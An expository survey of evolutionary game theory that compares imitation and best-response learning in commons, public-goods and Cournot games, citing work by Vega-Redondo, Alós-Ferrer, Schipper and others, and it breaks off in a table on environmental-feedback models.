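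Suppose a quarter of the population starts with each strategy. Predators earn 25, cooperators 3.5, safe players 2 and prey −25. Everyone who revises by best response becomes a predator, and the other three groups shrink at the same rate. By the time each of them is down to 2%, predators earn no more than 2 because there is hardly any prey left. Cooperators are also scarce and earn 1.2. Playing safe is now the best reply, and the population ends with everyone playing safe and earning 2.

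Imitators behave differently from the first step, because cooperators earn more than the average payoff and so their share grows. That average is 1.375, since the predators' gains cancel the prey's losses. The predators' share grows faster, but when the prey have gone and predation is no longer profitable, many cooperators remain to be copied. The population ends with everyone cooperating and earning 11. If 10 and 100 are replaced with larger numbers, the two rules lead to these different outcomes from almost every starting point.

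This does not make imitation the better rule in general. In another of Golman and Page's games, with three strategies, imitators end with a payoff of 1 each and best responders with 2. The strategy that pays 2 when everyone uses it does very badly against the strategy that pays 1. Its low payoffs there reduce the average, so the weaker strategy looks good by comparison and imitators adopt it. Best responders ignore the average and first move to a third strategy that is safe for the time being. The share of players using the strategy that pays 1 then shrinks until the strategy that pays 2 becomes the best reply.

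When a population mixes the rules, the result need not lie between the results of each rule alone. Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, studied people who sometimes imitate in proportion to payoffs and otherwise adopt the best reply if they meet someone who uses it. In a family of games with five strategies, each rule on its own leads to one equilibrium and the mixture leads to a third, which pays less than either. When the payoffs are extreme enough, this holds even if people use one of the rules very rarely. The games are contrived, as Golman and Page say of their three-strategy example, but they show that a small amount of a second rule can have a large effect.

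### The option to stay out

A more natural third option is not to take part. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2001), in *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games*, took the idea from Rousseau, whose stag hunters could leave the party and catch a hare alone. They called non-participants "loners" and gave them a fixed payoff, higher than people get in a group of free-riders but lower than they get in a group of contributors.

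Suppose loners earn 1 in the earlier game with n = 5 and r = 3. Of five people invited at random, the loners decline and the others play. If only one person is willing to play, that person also earns 1. The multiplier stays at 3 whatever the group size. The return on a contributed unit is therefore 0.6 in a group of five, 0.75 in a group of four, 1 in a group of three and 1.5 in a pair, where contributing is in a person's own interest.

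A free-rider still earns 1 more than each contributor in the same group, whatever the group's size. But contributors can earn more on average across all groups, because each contributor is sure to be in a group with at least one contributor, which makes a large difference in a small group. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. With these numbers, contributors earn more than free-riders whenever over 46% of the population stays out.

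The three strategies therefore form a cycle. Free-riding pays best when most people contribute, staying out pays best when most free-ride, and contributing pays best when most stay out, because the groups that form are then small. All three earn the same only when 27% contribute, 27% free-ride and 46% stay out.

Whether the population reaches that mix depends on the revision rule. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, found that under the replicator equation the population circles the mix forever, on a closed loop that depends on where it started. Under best response, the swings die down and the population settles at the mix. EvoLudo, a website with simulations of such games, describes a third rule, under which people copy anyone who did better, however small the lead. The mix can then attract or repel the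 population, depending on the game's parameters. In a simulation of 5,000 such imitators with the parameters above, the waves of contributing, free-riding and staying out persisted.

On the replicator's loops, every strategy's payoff averages 1 over time, which is what loners earn, so taking part brings no lasting gain over staying out. Gordon's fishery is similar, because boats keep arriving until fishing pays no more than other work. The average payoff is still higher than in the compulsory game, where everyone ends up free-riding and earns 0. If the multiplier r is 2 or less, no lasting mix of the three strategies exists, and under the replicator equation nearly everyone stays out for long periods, with short bursts of contributing in between.

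### Strategies that survive although they always pay less

In the compulsory game, contributing is a strictly dominated strategy: another strategy pays more whatever the other players do. The replicator equation always eliminates such a strategy if the one that dominates it is present, because the ratio of the dominated strategy's share to the dominating strategy's share shrinks steadily, even if the rest of the population never settles. Best responders never choose a dominated strategy. However, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011) proved in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics* that some sensible ways of learning do not eliminate dominated strategies.

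They imposed four mild requirements on the population equation:

- It responds smoothly to changes in payoffs and shares.
- Better-paying strategies tend to grow.
- The population doesn't come to rest while somebody could gain by switching.
- A best reply that nobody uses starts to appear.

Every equation that meets them lets a dominated strategy survive in some game.

Rock-paper-scissors with payoffs of 1 for a win and −2 for a loss shows how a strategy can survive even when another always does better. Under many equations for how a population's strategies change, play in this game never settles, so each strategy becomes popular in turn. Hofbauer and Sandholm added a "feeble twin" of scissors, which works like scissors but always has a payoff d lower. Under the Smith dynamic, people pick alternatives from a list instead of copying someone. When paper is common, the twin does much better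 than paper, so a paper player who considers the twin is likely to switch to it without comparing it with scissors. The twin repeatedly reaches at least 10% of the population for d up to 0.31, and at least 1% for d up to 0.66, a large disadvantage compared with payoffs of 1 and −2.

The replicator equation's immunity can disappear when a small share of revisions follow another rule. In a milder version of the game, where a loss lowers a player's payoff by 1.1, the twin also survives when 90% of revisions are imitation and 10% follow the Smith dynamic. The best-response result similarly fails when people make logit errors, which can leave the twin with far more users than the errors alone would produce.

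All this depends on payoffs that keep changing. Once play settles under an equation that meets the four requirements, only best replies remain. Play always settles in the compulsory public-goods game with two strategies, so Hofbauer and Sandholm give no reason to expect contributors to survive there.

Some kinds of imitation do give one. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, split imitation into two steps, in which a person notices somebody and then decides whether to copy them. The replicator equation assumes that people notice each strategy exactly as often as others use it. Suppose instead that a person who meets someone with their own strategy learns little from it and tries once more. They then copy the person they notice with a probability proportional to that person's payoff. Users of the common strategy often meet one another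 and get a second chance to notice the rare one, which helps the rare strategy. If the two payoffs are fixed, the worse strategy survives whenever its payoff is more than half the better one's. It keeps a fifth of the population if its payoff is two thirds of the better one's, and a third if its payoff is 80% of the better one's.

The same rule sustains contributions in the game with n = 5 and r = 3. When earnings include the unit that a free-rider keeps, free-riders earn 1 + 2.4x on average and contributors earn 0.6 + 2.4x, where x is the share of contributors. That share then settles at 30% from any starting mix of the two.

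Seeking confirmation has the opposite effect. Suppose each person meets two others, keeps their strategy if either of them shares it, and otherwise considers copying one of the two. This rule protects common strategies. In the same game, if more than 55% contribute at the start, everyone ends up contributing and earning 2 more than if nobody did, although each of them could gain 0.4 by stopping. Below 55%, contributions fall to zero.

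Both results depend on people copying a strategy because its users earn a lot, without comparing those earnings with their own. Mertikopoulos and Viossat point out that if people switch only to strategies that pay more than their own, a dominated strategy disappears when there are only two strategies. With more strategies it can survive under this rule too, but again only in games where play keeps cycling.

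## Copying one's own rivals: why use passes the Nash level

In a large population, imitators mostly watch people whose payoffs they do not affect. The eight users of the commons are in a different position if they can see only each other. Suppose each of them copies whoever earned most in the last round. All eight face the same net return per unit, 144 − X, so if one takes a units and another takes b, the first is ahead by

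(a − b)(144 − X).

While the net return is positive, the heaviest user earns most, even if the extra use lowers that user's own payoff.

### How a loss spreads

Suppose eight users start at the Nash equilibrium, each taking 16 units and earning 256. If one user moves to 18, the total rises to 130, the net return falls to 14 per unit, and that user earns 252, 4 less than before. But the other seven, who still take 16, earn only 224. Users who compare payoffs and copy the highest earner therefore switch to 18. Once everyone has switched, they all earn nothing.

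Best responders would do the opposite. After the same slip, each of the other seven sees the rest of the group taking 114 units and cuts back to 15, while the user who slipped returns to 16. If only some of them revise in each round, the group eventually returns to 16 each.

The table shows what happens when one user changes their take and the other seven do not.

| Everyone's take before | One user moves to | That user earns | The others earn | Do the others copy? |
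|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 | 252 | 224 | Yes |
| 18 | 16 | 32 | 36 | No |
| 18 | 20 | −40 | −36 | No |
| 18 | 9 | 81 | 162 | No |
| 20 | 18 | −252 | −280 | Yes |

When all eight users take 18 units, a change by one of them does not spread. In the fourth row, one user cuts back to 9 units, the best reply to seven others who take 18. That user gains 81, but the others each gain 162 without changing anything. In the next round the user sees their higher payoffs and goes back to 18. Alós-Ferrer and Ania (2005), in *The evolutionary stability of perfectly competitive behavior*, stress that even someone who picks a best reply falls behind the rest in this way.

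The group need not climb steadily to 18 units each. From 16 each, the others copy any increase up to the limit of 30, since a user who jumps to 30 earns 60 while the rest earn 32. If they all follow, total use is 240 and everyone loses 2,880. From there they copy any reduction. They can also undershoot 18, because if everyone takes 19, one user who drops to anywhere from 12 to 18 does better than the rest. *Evolving Rules* establishes the same pattern for Cournot markets in general. Below the competitive output, rivals copy increases, including some that overshoot it, and above it they copy decreases, including some that undershoot it. The competitive output is the only one from which no single change spreads.

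### Counting mistakes

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that imitation leads Cournot markets to the competitive outcome. Firms choose outputs from a finite list and copy one that earned the most in the last round, but with a small probability ε they pick an output at random. As ε approaches zero, the market spends almost all its time in the competitive outcome, which is therefore the only stochastically stable state. The proof compares how many random choices it takes to reach a state with how many it takes to leave it.

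Without mistakes, copying eventually leads all users to take the same amount. In every round there is some chance that they all copy the same top earner, after which they have nothing different to copy. If each of the eight users can take any whole number of units from 0 to 30, the group can get stuck at any of these 31 amounts.

A single mistake can take the group from any of these states to 18. Suppose that k users take 18 units and the other 8 − k take s units. The net return is then (8 − k)(18 − s), so those who take 18 are ahead by

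(8 − k)(18 − s)².

A user who takes 18 units earns more than one who takes 9 whenever the group contains both. If everyone takes the efficient 9 units and one user switches to 18, that user earns 567 more than each of the others, who can then copy the switch.

Leaving 18 is harder, because a single user who tries another amount s earns (18 − s)² less than each of the others. Even if seven users switched to the same new amount, they would earn less than the one who stayed. The group can leave 18 only if two users make different mistakes at about the same time. For example, if one drops to 10 and another rises to 20, the net return is 6, and the user who takes 20 earns 120, while those still at 18 earn 108.

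Two mistakes in the same round are much rarer than one. If all eight users revise in every round and each errs once in a thousand rounds, somebody errs about every 125 rounds, but two of them err in the same round only about once in 36,000. As mistakes become rarer, the ratio between these two waits grows, and the group spends a larger share of its time at 18. Alós-Ferrer and Ania add that the expected wait before the group first reaches the competitive state grows in proportion to 1/ε, whatever the size of the group. Other results of this type often require many simultaneous mistakes, so the predicted state can take extremely long to appear.

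### Getting ahead by doing harm

Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, had already defined the kind of stability that fits this case. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers with a different strategy cannot spread in a population that uses it. Such a strategy is always a Nash equilibrium in a very large population, but in a small one a newcomer also changes everyone else's payoff. Schaffer's version therefore requires only that a lone deviator earns no more than the others do after the deviation. In the commons, 18 units pass this test and 16 do not.

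Copying the highest earner can lead a group to a level of use that is a Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which each player cares only about the gap between their own payoff and the others'. Economists and biologists call it spite when someone accepts a loss in a move that harms others more. The user who moved from 16 to 18 gave up 4 and lowered each of the others' payoffs by 32. Spite in this sense doesn't require anyone to wish others harm, because the copiers see only which amount earned most.

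Schaffer used this argument in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* against Milton Friedman's conjecture that firms which survive competition behave as if they maximised profit. A firm with enough market power to affect the price can give up some profit, hurt its rivals more, and outlive them.

### Which games work this way

Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, and Alós-Ferrer and Ania independently extended the theorem beyond markets to aggregative, submodular games. In these games, a player's payoff depends only on their own action and a total of everyone's actions, and a higher total never makes a larger action more attractive. Commons games are examples, as are contests in which people spend money to win a prize.

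In such a game, let s* be the action a player would choose if they treated the total as fixed and everyone else chose s* too. In the commons, s* is 18 units. If some players choose more than s*, the total rises and larger actions become less attractive, so players at s* do better than those above it. If some choose less, the total falls and larger actions become more attractive, so players at s* do better than those below it. Players at s* therefore stay ahead however many others switch to a single different action, and the argument from counting mistakes applies again.

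For their dynamic result, Alós-Ferrer and Ania require s* to be strictly better than every alternative for a given total. The eight-user commons narrowly fails this condition, because every amount gives a payoff of zero when the net return is zero. But we can still see directly from the formula (8 − k)(18 − s)² that users at 18 have strictly higher payoffs than the others.

Copying rivals does the most additional damage in small groups. With two users of the same commons, the Nash level is 48 units each, which preserves 89% of the possible payoff. Copying raises use to 72 units each, which leaves no payoff. The Nash equilibrium preserves only 39.5% with eight users and about 4% with a hundred, so imitation has little left to destroy. Atzenhoffer (2008), in *Evolutionary Stability in Common Pool Resources*, proves that the gap between the two outcomes also closes with more users in a commons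 where output rises ever more slowly with effort. Atzenhoffer suggests that imitation might explain rapid deforestation in South America, but offers no evidence that the people who clear the land copy one another.

### Free-riding when contributing pays

In a public-goods game, copying rivals can eliminate an action that is best for everyone, including the person who takes it. In a group of five with r = 6, contributing raises a person's own payoff by 6/5 − 1 = 0.2. If three people contribute, each member receives 3.6 from the pot, so the two free-riders earn 3.6 and the contributors earn 2.6 after subtracting their contribution of 1. A free-rider who switched to contributing would earn 3.8, but an imitator sees only that free-riders earn 1 more than contributors, and so copies the free-riders.

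As in the earlier example with r = 5, someone who stops while the rest contribute loses a little but comes out ahead of them, so the others stop as well. When nobody contributes, everyone gains 0. A person who then contributes alone gains 0.2, so best responders would all contribute. But the other four gain 1.2, so imitators don't follow. If people can give only all or nothing, one mistake is enough to undo full contribution, while restoring it takes five in the same round.

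The outcome is similar when a public good depends on its weakest part. Suppose five villagers each build one section of a dike, which protects them only up to the height of its lowest section. Each gains 2 per metre of that height and pays 1 per metre of their own section. If all build to the same height, no villager gains by changing alone, so every common height is a Nash equilibrium. At 3 metres, each villager nets 3. If one stops at 2 metres, that villager nets 2 and the others net 1, so the others copy the lower height next time. Alós-Ferrer and Ania find that zero effort is the only choice in this kind of game that is evolutionarily stable in Schaffer's sense.

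### Rivals and counterparts

In Cournot markets, Schlag's imitators reach the Nash equilibrium, while Vega-Redondo's reach the competitive outcome. Apesteguia and colleagues concluded that the difference comes from whom players compare themselves with. In their game, nine players form three groups of three in each round. Every group contains one player in each of three positions, and players keep their positions throughout. Each player earns x(120 − X), where x is the player's own choice and X is the group's total, as in a commons with three users. The Nash level is 30 each and the competitive level is 40.

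If all nine players choose 30, each earns 900. If one of them moves to 36, that player earns 864 and the two rivals in the same group drop to 720. Rivals who compare payoffs within the group copy the move, because 864 is more than 720. The players in the same position in the other two groups still earn 900, so they have no reason to copy it. If the player who moved compares payoffs with them, that player sees the loss and returns to 30.

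In the second half of the proof, Apesteguia and colleagues construct sequences of single mistakes that lead from any other state to 30 when people copy their counterparts. If players see both rivals and counterparts, the long-run outcome depends on how they judge an action that has earned different amounts in different places. The stochastically stable outcomes are 30 and 36 if they judge it by its average payoff, and 30, 36 and 40 if they judge it by its highest.

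These are long-run results, so Apesteguia and colleagues also simulated 100 populations for 60 rounds, with a fifth of all choices made at random. The average choice was 37.7 among players who watched their rivals, 30.3 among those who watched their counterparts, and 33.6 among those who watched both. Laboratory groups showed the same order with smaller differences. In the simulations, players who watched their rivals settled within about ten rounds, while those who watched their counterparts took much longer, because three players in the same position who all make the same choice have no different choice to copy.

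The reference group also determines when the replicator equation is a fair description of imitation. Return to the public-goods game with r = 6, and let the groups of five form at random from a larger population. When a contributor and a free-rider from different groups compare payoffs, the contributor is ahead by 0.2 on average. When they come from the same group, the free-rider is always ahead by 1. If a share w of all comparisons take place within groups, and people copy with a probability proportional to the lead, the share x of contributors changes on average according to

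x' = x(1 − x)[0.2(1 − w) − w].

With w = 0 this is the replicator equation, and contributing spreads. With w = 1 the equation has the same form, but the number in brackets is −1 and no longer measures what a person gains by switching. Contributing spreads only if w is below one sixth. A person who looks at a random other person in a village of N people picks a member of their own group with probability 4/(N − 1), which is one sixth when N = 25. With random comparisons, the replicator equation is therefore accurate in a village of thousands but has the wrong sign in a village of twenty. It also has the wrong sign in a large village where people mostly compare themselves with their own group.

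### Playing against an imitator

*Unbeatable Imitation* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2010) starts from an experiment in which people played a two-firm market against computer programs. On average, people easily beat every program except one that copied the more successful player, even though a cleverer opponent can predict an imitator's every move.

To find out how general this is, Duersch and colleagues matched an imitator against the toughest opponent they could define. The imitator copies the opponent's last action if it earned strictly more than the imitator's own, and otherwise repeats its own action. The opponent knows this rule and the imitator's first action, is infinitely patient, and tries to maximise the total amount by which its payoffs exceed the imitator's. Duersch and colleagues call imitation "essentially unbeatable" if this total, over infinitely many rounds, never exceeds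 the largest payoff gap possible in a single round.

The commons with two users is such a game. If the opponent takes x and the imitator takes y, the opponent's lead is

x(144 − x) − y(144 − y).

Each part of the lead depends on only one person's take and is largest when that take is 72 units. Suppose the imitator starts at 48. An opponent who goes straight to 72 earns 1,728 against the imitator's 1,152, a lead of 576. An opponent who goes to 60 first leads by 432, and moving to 72 after the imitator has copied the 60 adds 144 to that lead, for the same total. Once the imitator is at 72, no take lets the opponent earn more than the imitator. If the opponent also stays at 72, both earn nothing from then on.

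The same limit holds for two-person public-goods games and for every symmetric game with two players and two actions. It fails in rock-paper-scissors, where the opponent can win every round by playing whatever beats the imitator's next move. Duersch and colleagues prove that in a finite symmetric two-player game, an opponent can increase the lead without limit only if the game contains such a cycle, a set of actions in which each one earns less than some other in the set when the two meet.

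A patient opponent who cares only about their own earnings would stay at the efficient 36 units. If both users of the commons take 36, each earns 2,592 per round. An opponent who moves up to 54 earns 2,916 once, but the imitator then copies the 54, and the opponent can never again earn more than 2,025 in a round. Cutting back does not help, because the imitator does not copy a smaller take that earns less. In this case, the imitator's copying keeps use of the commons at the efficient level.

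A best responder, who looks only one round ahead, does badly against an imitator. Suppose the imitator takes 72 units. The best reply is 36, which earns the imitator 2,592 and the best responder 1,296. Neither then changes, because the imitator is already ahead and the best responder cannot earn more by taking a different amount. Duersch and colleagues cite a 2009 proof by Schipper that in Cournot markets with both types, imitators earn more on average in the long run.

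That advantage does not guarantee that imitation takes over when people can also change their revision rule. In *Evolving Rules*, firms judge each rule by the average profit it has brought its users since they adopted it. For example, if eight imitators have earned nothing in nine rounds at 18 units each, and one then switches to best response, it takes 9 units and earns 81. The other seven earn 162 in that round, but their average over ten rounds is only 16.2, so best response looks better and they may adopt it. If they all do, the group settles at 16 units each, and each firm earns 256 per round.

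The group can also return to imitation. If one best responder at 16 units switches to imitation by mistake, that user still takes 16 and earns the same as everyone else, so the others may adopt imitation by chance. A single mistake in the amount can then lead the group to 18 units each. When people make mistakes about rules less often than about amounts, two states persist in the long run, one with eight imitators who take 18 units each and one with eight best responders who take 16.

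## Conditions that weaken or reverse the effect of copying rivals

The eight users of the commons end up at 18 units each if they remember only the last round, have equal costs, and all keep copying the highest earner. Changing any of these assumptions can change the outcome, and some changes lead to the efficient 9 units each instead.

### Remembering the round before

Vega-Redondo's imitators remember only the last round, so they cannot see that the person they copy earned less than before. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, extended their memory to two or more rounds. They still copy the action that earned most, but now it can come from any of those rounds.

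In the table, one user changes their take while the other seven do not.

| Everyone's take before (payoff) | One user moves to | That user earns | The others earn | Copiers who recall one round take | Copiers who recall two rounds take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (648) | 16 | 1,040 | 585 | 16 | 16 |
| 16 (256) | 18 | 252 | 224 | 18 | 16 |
| 17 (136) | 18 | 126 | 119 | 18 | 17 |
| 17 (136) | 16 | 144 | 153 | 17 | 17 |
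| 20 (−320) | 18 | −252 | −280 | 18 | 18 |

In the second row, everyone remembers that 16 units earned 256, so they go back to 16 without needing to know the payoff formula. When one player alone moves away from a Nash equilibrium, that player's payoff falls, so anyone who remembers the previous round can see the mistake.

Memory also stabilizes the levels between Nash and open access. At 17 units, a user who takes more earns less than everyone did before, and one who takes less earns less than the others, so neither change spreads. Alós-Ferrer proves that every output level from Nash to competitive is stochastically stable, because leaving any of them takes two mistakes in the same round.

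In the commons, if one user drops from 16 units to 15 while another rises to 17, the net return stays at 16 per unit. The second user earns 272, the highest payoff anyone remembers, so the others copy the 17. Moving down from 18 to 16 takes more steps. If one user takes nothing while another rises to 20, the net return is 16 per unit and the user who takes 20 earns 320. Once all eight take 20, each loses 320. If one user then cuts back to 16, that user loses less than 320 and less than the others, so they follow.

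These levels need not be equally common. *Cournot vs. Walras* (Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier, 2017) simulates such markets and finds that they spend most of their time at or near the competitive output. With longer memory they spend more time at the Nash level, but the competitive outcome still dominates. *Robustness of perfectly competitive equilibria to memory in imitative learning* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2009) proves that competitive outcomes also remain stochastically stable with memory in the wider class of games that includes commons games.

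This kind of memory does not help a group at the efficient level. In the first row of the table, the best payoff anyone remembers is 1,040, so everyone moves to 16 units. By the time they forget the 1,040, they have also forgotten that 9 units used to earn 648.

### Judging an action by its average

*Cooperation through Imitation* (Bergin and Bernhardt, 2006) changes the assumption about memory. Users average what each action earned over all the rounds they can recall, and they copy the action with the highest average.

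A single very high payoff then loses its influence. After one user moves from 9 to 16 and earns 1,040, all eight take 16 and earn 256 each. The average payoff for 16 falls to 648 after one such round and to 517 after two, while the average for 9 is still close to 648, so the group returns to 9.

Users take longer to learn that a smaller increase in what they take leaves them worse off. A user who moves from 9 to 10 units earns 710, but when everyone takes 10 they all earn 640. The average payoff for 10 units falls below the average for 9 only after eight or nine rounds at 640. By then, users who recall only five rounds have forgotten what they earned from 9 units, so they stay at 10.

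A long memory can also help a group escape from overuse. Suppose all eight users have long taken 18 units and earned nothing. If one cuts back to 9, that user earns 81 and the others earn 162 each. But if users compare average earnings over the last 20 rounds, taking 18 has averaged 8.1 and taking 9 has averaged 81, so they all copy the cut and earn 648 each from then on. If the group starts at the Nash level of 16 units each, two users have to cut back to 9 in the same round for the others to follow. Those two earn 270 each, while the average for 16 is 267.

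Eight simultaneous mistakes, one per user, are enough to bring the group to 9 units, however long people remember. But the number of mistakes needed to move the group away from 9 grows with memory. Bergin and Bernhardt prove that if memory is long enough, the efficient outcome is the only stochastically stable one. In their example with two firms and three output levels, remembering 14 rounds is enough. If people only avoid the action with the lowest average payoff, long memory still keeps the long-run outcome between the efficient and Nash levels.

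The result depends on old payoffs predicting present ones well. Bergin and Bernhardt justify giving all rounds equal weight by assuming that the environment does not change. The result can also take a long time to appear. In the 1,200-round market experiment of *From Imitation to Collusion*, output was highly competitive within 50 rounds, began to fall after 100, and eventually dropped far into the collusive range. Averaging predicts a change in this direction, though players could have had other reasons to cut output.

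### One user with lower costs

A high payoff is a less reliable sign of a good choice when some users have lower costs than others. Suppose that one of the eight users receives 2 extra points per round whatever they do, because they live closer to the pasture. Everyone takes 18 units, and then this user moves to 19. The net return per unit falls to −1, so the favoured user finishes with −19 + 2 = −17 and the others with −18. The others then copy the 19, although the favoured user is ahead only because of the bonus.

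Once the group has left 18, single mistakes by any user can take it anywhere:

- When everyone takes 19, a user who cuts back to 12 loses 12 while the others lose about 19, so the group moves to 12.
- From there, a user who jumps to 30 earns 900 while the others earn 360, so the group moves to 30.
- At 30, the group copies a cut to any smaller amount, including 9.

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2008), in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, prove that any difference in fixed costs, however small, has this effect in Cournot markets if firms can adjust output in small enough steps. In the long run, every state in which all firms produce the same amount then occurs some of the time. In their simulations of three-firm markets, a bonus of 50 per round for one firm raised average profits by 35% to 38%, excluding the bonus. The simulations lasted 60 rounds, and firms picked an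 output at random 10% or 20% of the time.

They then tested the prediction with 45 students in fixed groups of three, who also played 60 rounds. As in the earlier three-person game, the Nash level was 30 and the competitive level 40. The students did not know the payoff formula, but they saw what everyone in their group chose and earned. In eight of the 15 groups, one player received a bonus of 50 per round, which the experimenters did not mention.

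The bonus made no significant difference. The average choice was 34.7 with it and 34.1 without it, and the most common choice was 40 in both cases. Profits were about 40% below the Nash level either way. The link between seeing rivals' payoffs and competing hard was therefore much more robust than the theorem meant to explain it.

Apesteguia and colleagues suggest that the students may have been trying to get ahead of one another. A fixed bonus adds the same amount to a player's lead whatever that player chooses, so it does not change which choice gives the largest lead. But the researchers could not tell this motive apart from imitation. In the published version, Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) propose that people mix imitation with other kinds of learning, a mix that explains the choices fairly well.

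### Copying the average or the good example

Suppose each of eight users copies the average take of the other seven. If seven take 9 units and one takes 17, the group average is 10. In the next round the heavy user drops to 9 and the others rise to about 10.1. Each user's distance from 10 shrinks to a seventh in every round, and total use stays at 80. The heavy user eventually raises the others' take by one unit but gains no lasting advantage.

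Restraint therefore lasts under this rule, but so does overuse. Villena and Zecchetto suggest that people might copy the average because it reciprocates others' restraint or overuse, and because the average choice seems unlikely to be far wrong. They also show that copying the average can stabilize best responders, who may overshoot when they all react at once. If each user's take is a weighted average of the best reply and the others' average take, total use converges to the Nash level as long as the weight on the best reply is positive but not too large (below 4/9 with eight users).

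A group moves towards efficiency when its members follow the exemplary user, whose take would be best for the group if everyone adopted it. The exemplary user copies the most exemplary of the others. Suppose eight users each take 18 units and one then cuts back to 9. If all had taken 9, each would have earned 648, so the other seven switch to 9. The user who cut back returns to 18, because all the others had taken 18, but joins them at 9 one round later. If one user then raises their take to 10, nobody follows.

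Offerman and colleagues proved that the efficient outcome is the only stochastically stable state under this rule. People following it do not need to see one another's payoffs, but they must be able to tell which take would be better for the group. They must also copy someone who has just earned less than they did, since the user who cut back to 9 earned only half as much as the others. Villena and Zecchetto expect people to copy the highest earner more often, because a list of payoffs shows at once who that is.

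### Imitators among best responders

So far everyone in the group has used the same rule. *Imitators and Optimizers in Cournot Oligopoly* (Schipper, 2005) combines firms that copy the top earner with firms that choose their best reply to the last round. Schipper set out to prove Friedman's conjecture about profit-maximising firms but found the reverse.

In the commons game, a player who takes x units while the others take O earns x(144 − O − x). This payoff is largest when x equals the net return per unit, 144 − O − x. If that return is R, a best responder therefore takes R units and earns R², while an imitator who takes a units earns aR. The imitator earns more whenever a is larger than R.

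Suppose one imitator and seven best responders all take 16 units, and the imitator moves to 24 by mistake. The net return per unit falls to 8, so the imitator earns 192 and the others earn 128 each. Because the imitator earns the most, it stays at 24. The best responders cut back, and if only a few of them revise at a time, they settle at 15 units each. The net return is then 15 per unit, so the imitator earns 360 and each best responder earns 225. The imitator has unintentionally taken a position like that of the leader in von Stackelberg's model, where one firm commits to an output and the others adapt to it.

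With four imitators and four best responders, the group can settle with each imitator taking 21 units and each best responder taking 12. Each imitator then earns 252 and each best responder 144, both less than the 256 they would earn at the Nash equilibrium. A best responder who copied the imitators and took 21 units would earn only 63, so best responders have no immediate reason to switch.

Schipper proves that imitators and best responders earn the same at only one resting point, the Nash equilibrium, and that the market does not spend all its time there in the long run. Imitators therefore earn more on average. The proof covers markets in which each additional unit costs more to produce than the last. If the cost per unit is constant and output has no upper limit, imitators can expand until the net return is zero, the best responders produce nothing, and neither type earns anything.

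An imitator with a longer memory may lose this advantage. The user who moved from 16 to 24 at first earned 192, down from 256. An imitator who remembered the 256 would have returned to 16 before the others cut back. Schipper suspects that such imitators do worse than those who remember only the last round.

### When people can change their rule

Schipper conjectured that imitation would eventually take over if firms could also choose their rule. The model in *Evolving Rules* contradicts this, because a single change of rule can move the market away from the competitive outcome.

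Firms in the model adopt only rules that some firm already uses, and they always have some chance of adopting the one with the best record. If firms make no mistakes, they therefore all end up using the same rule.

The effect of copying rivals can weaken when users are able to switch to best response. In the earlier example with eight imitators using 18 units each, a user who switches cuts back to 9 units and earns more than the imitators have averaged, so the others may switch too.

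The new rule can also spread before anybody changes how much they take. If the new best responder has not yet had a chance to revise and still takes 18 units, all eight users continue to earn nothing. Both rules then earn the same payoff, so the others may adopt best response by chance. Once all eight use it, they move to 16 units each. This can happen without users comparing present payoffs with past ones.

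The two long-run states described earlier, best responders at 16 units and imitators at 18, depend on people making mistakes about rules less often than mistakes about amounts. If people make both kinds equally often, the open-access outcome is no longer harder to leave than other states, and imitators can settle at any amount from 0 to 30. With only two users and no limit of 30, the range runs from the Nash level of 48 up to 96, which is well above the open-access level of 72.

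Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025), in *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, asked a similar question about the rationality parameter β. Two players repeatedly play a game with two options. From time to time, one of them compares their current payoff with what the other option would have earned against the same partner. The more they would gain by switching, the more likely they are to switch. A higher β makes players better at finding the option that pays more. Players who earn more have more offspring, who inherit their β with small random changes.

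In the prisoner's dilemma, natural selection raises β, a player's accuracy, without limit because the more accurate player defects more often and earns more than the partner. Two accurate players nevertheless earn less than two inaccurate ones. In many snowdrift games, however, β settles at a finite value, 5.58 in one example. When a player with β = 5 met one with β = 15, the less accurate player earned more on average, 0.86 against 0.52.

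Inaccuracy can help in games where shovelling alone is only slightly better than staying stuck. A careless driver who is doing all the shovelling sometimes stops by mistake, leaving both drivers stuck. The more accurate driver is then more likely to notice that shovelling is better and start. An accurate driver who is doing all the shovelling rarely stops, so the careless one can go on waiting in the car. Couto and colleagues found that in many stag hunts the population can split into groups with different values of β.

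## A resource that changes with use

The eight users of the commons faced the same payoff formula in every round, however much they had taken before. A real pasture has less grass after a year of heavy grazing, which changes what a herder gains by grazing more. Behaviour and the resource then affect each other, and a group can lose the resource as well as the income from it.

Weitz and colleagues (2016) started a line of models of this kind with *An Oscillating Tragedy of the Commons in Replicator Dynamics with Game-Environment Feedback*. A large population of imitators uses a resource whose stock n lies between 0 (exhausted) and 1 (full). A share x of people cooperate by holding back, and the rest defect by using the resource heavily. The stock changes at the speed

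n' = εn(1 − n)(θx − (1 − x)).

Heavy users deplete the stock at rate 1, people who hold back restore it at rate θ, and ε sets how fast the stock changes compared with behaviour. The stock recovers only if more than 1/(1 + θ) of people hold back, which is 55.6% if θ = 0.8 and a third if θ = 2. The factor n(1 − n) keeps the stock n between 0 and 1. It also means that a stock that has reached zero stays there, much as imitators cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses.

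Payoffs also depend on the stock. The model has one game for a full resource and another for an exhausted one, and averages their payoffs with weights n and 1 − n. Four numbers then describe people's incentives. Tilman, Plotkin and Akçay (2020) named them in *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks*. The table lists the numbers for three examples, which lead imitators to three different outcomes.

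| Incentive | Collapse (θ = 0.8) | Lasting stock (θ = 1) | Growing cycles (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead an environmental movement: gain from holding back when the resource is exhausted and others use it heavily | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Follow an environmental movement: gain from holding back when it is exhausted and others hold back | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Lead a gold rush: gain from heavy use when it is full and others hold back | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
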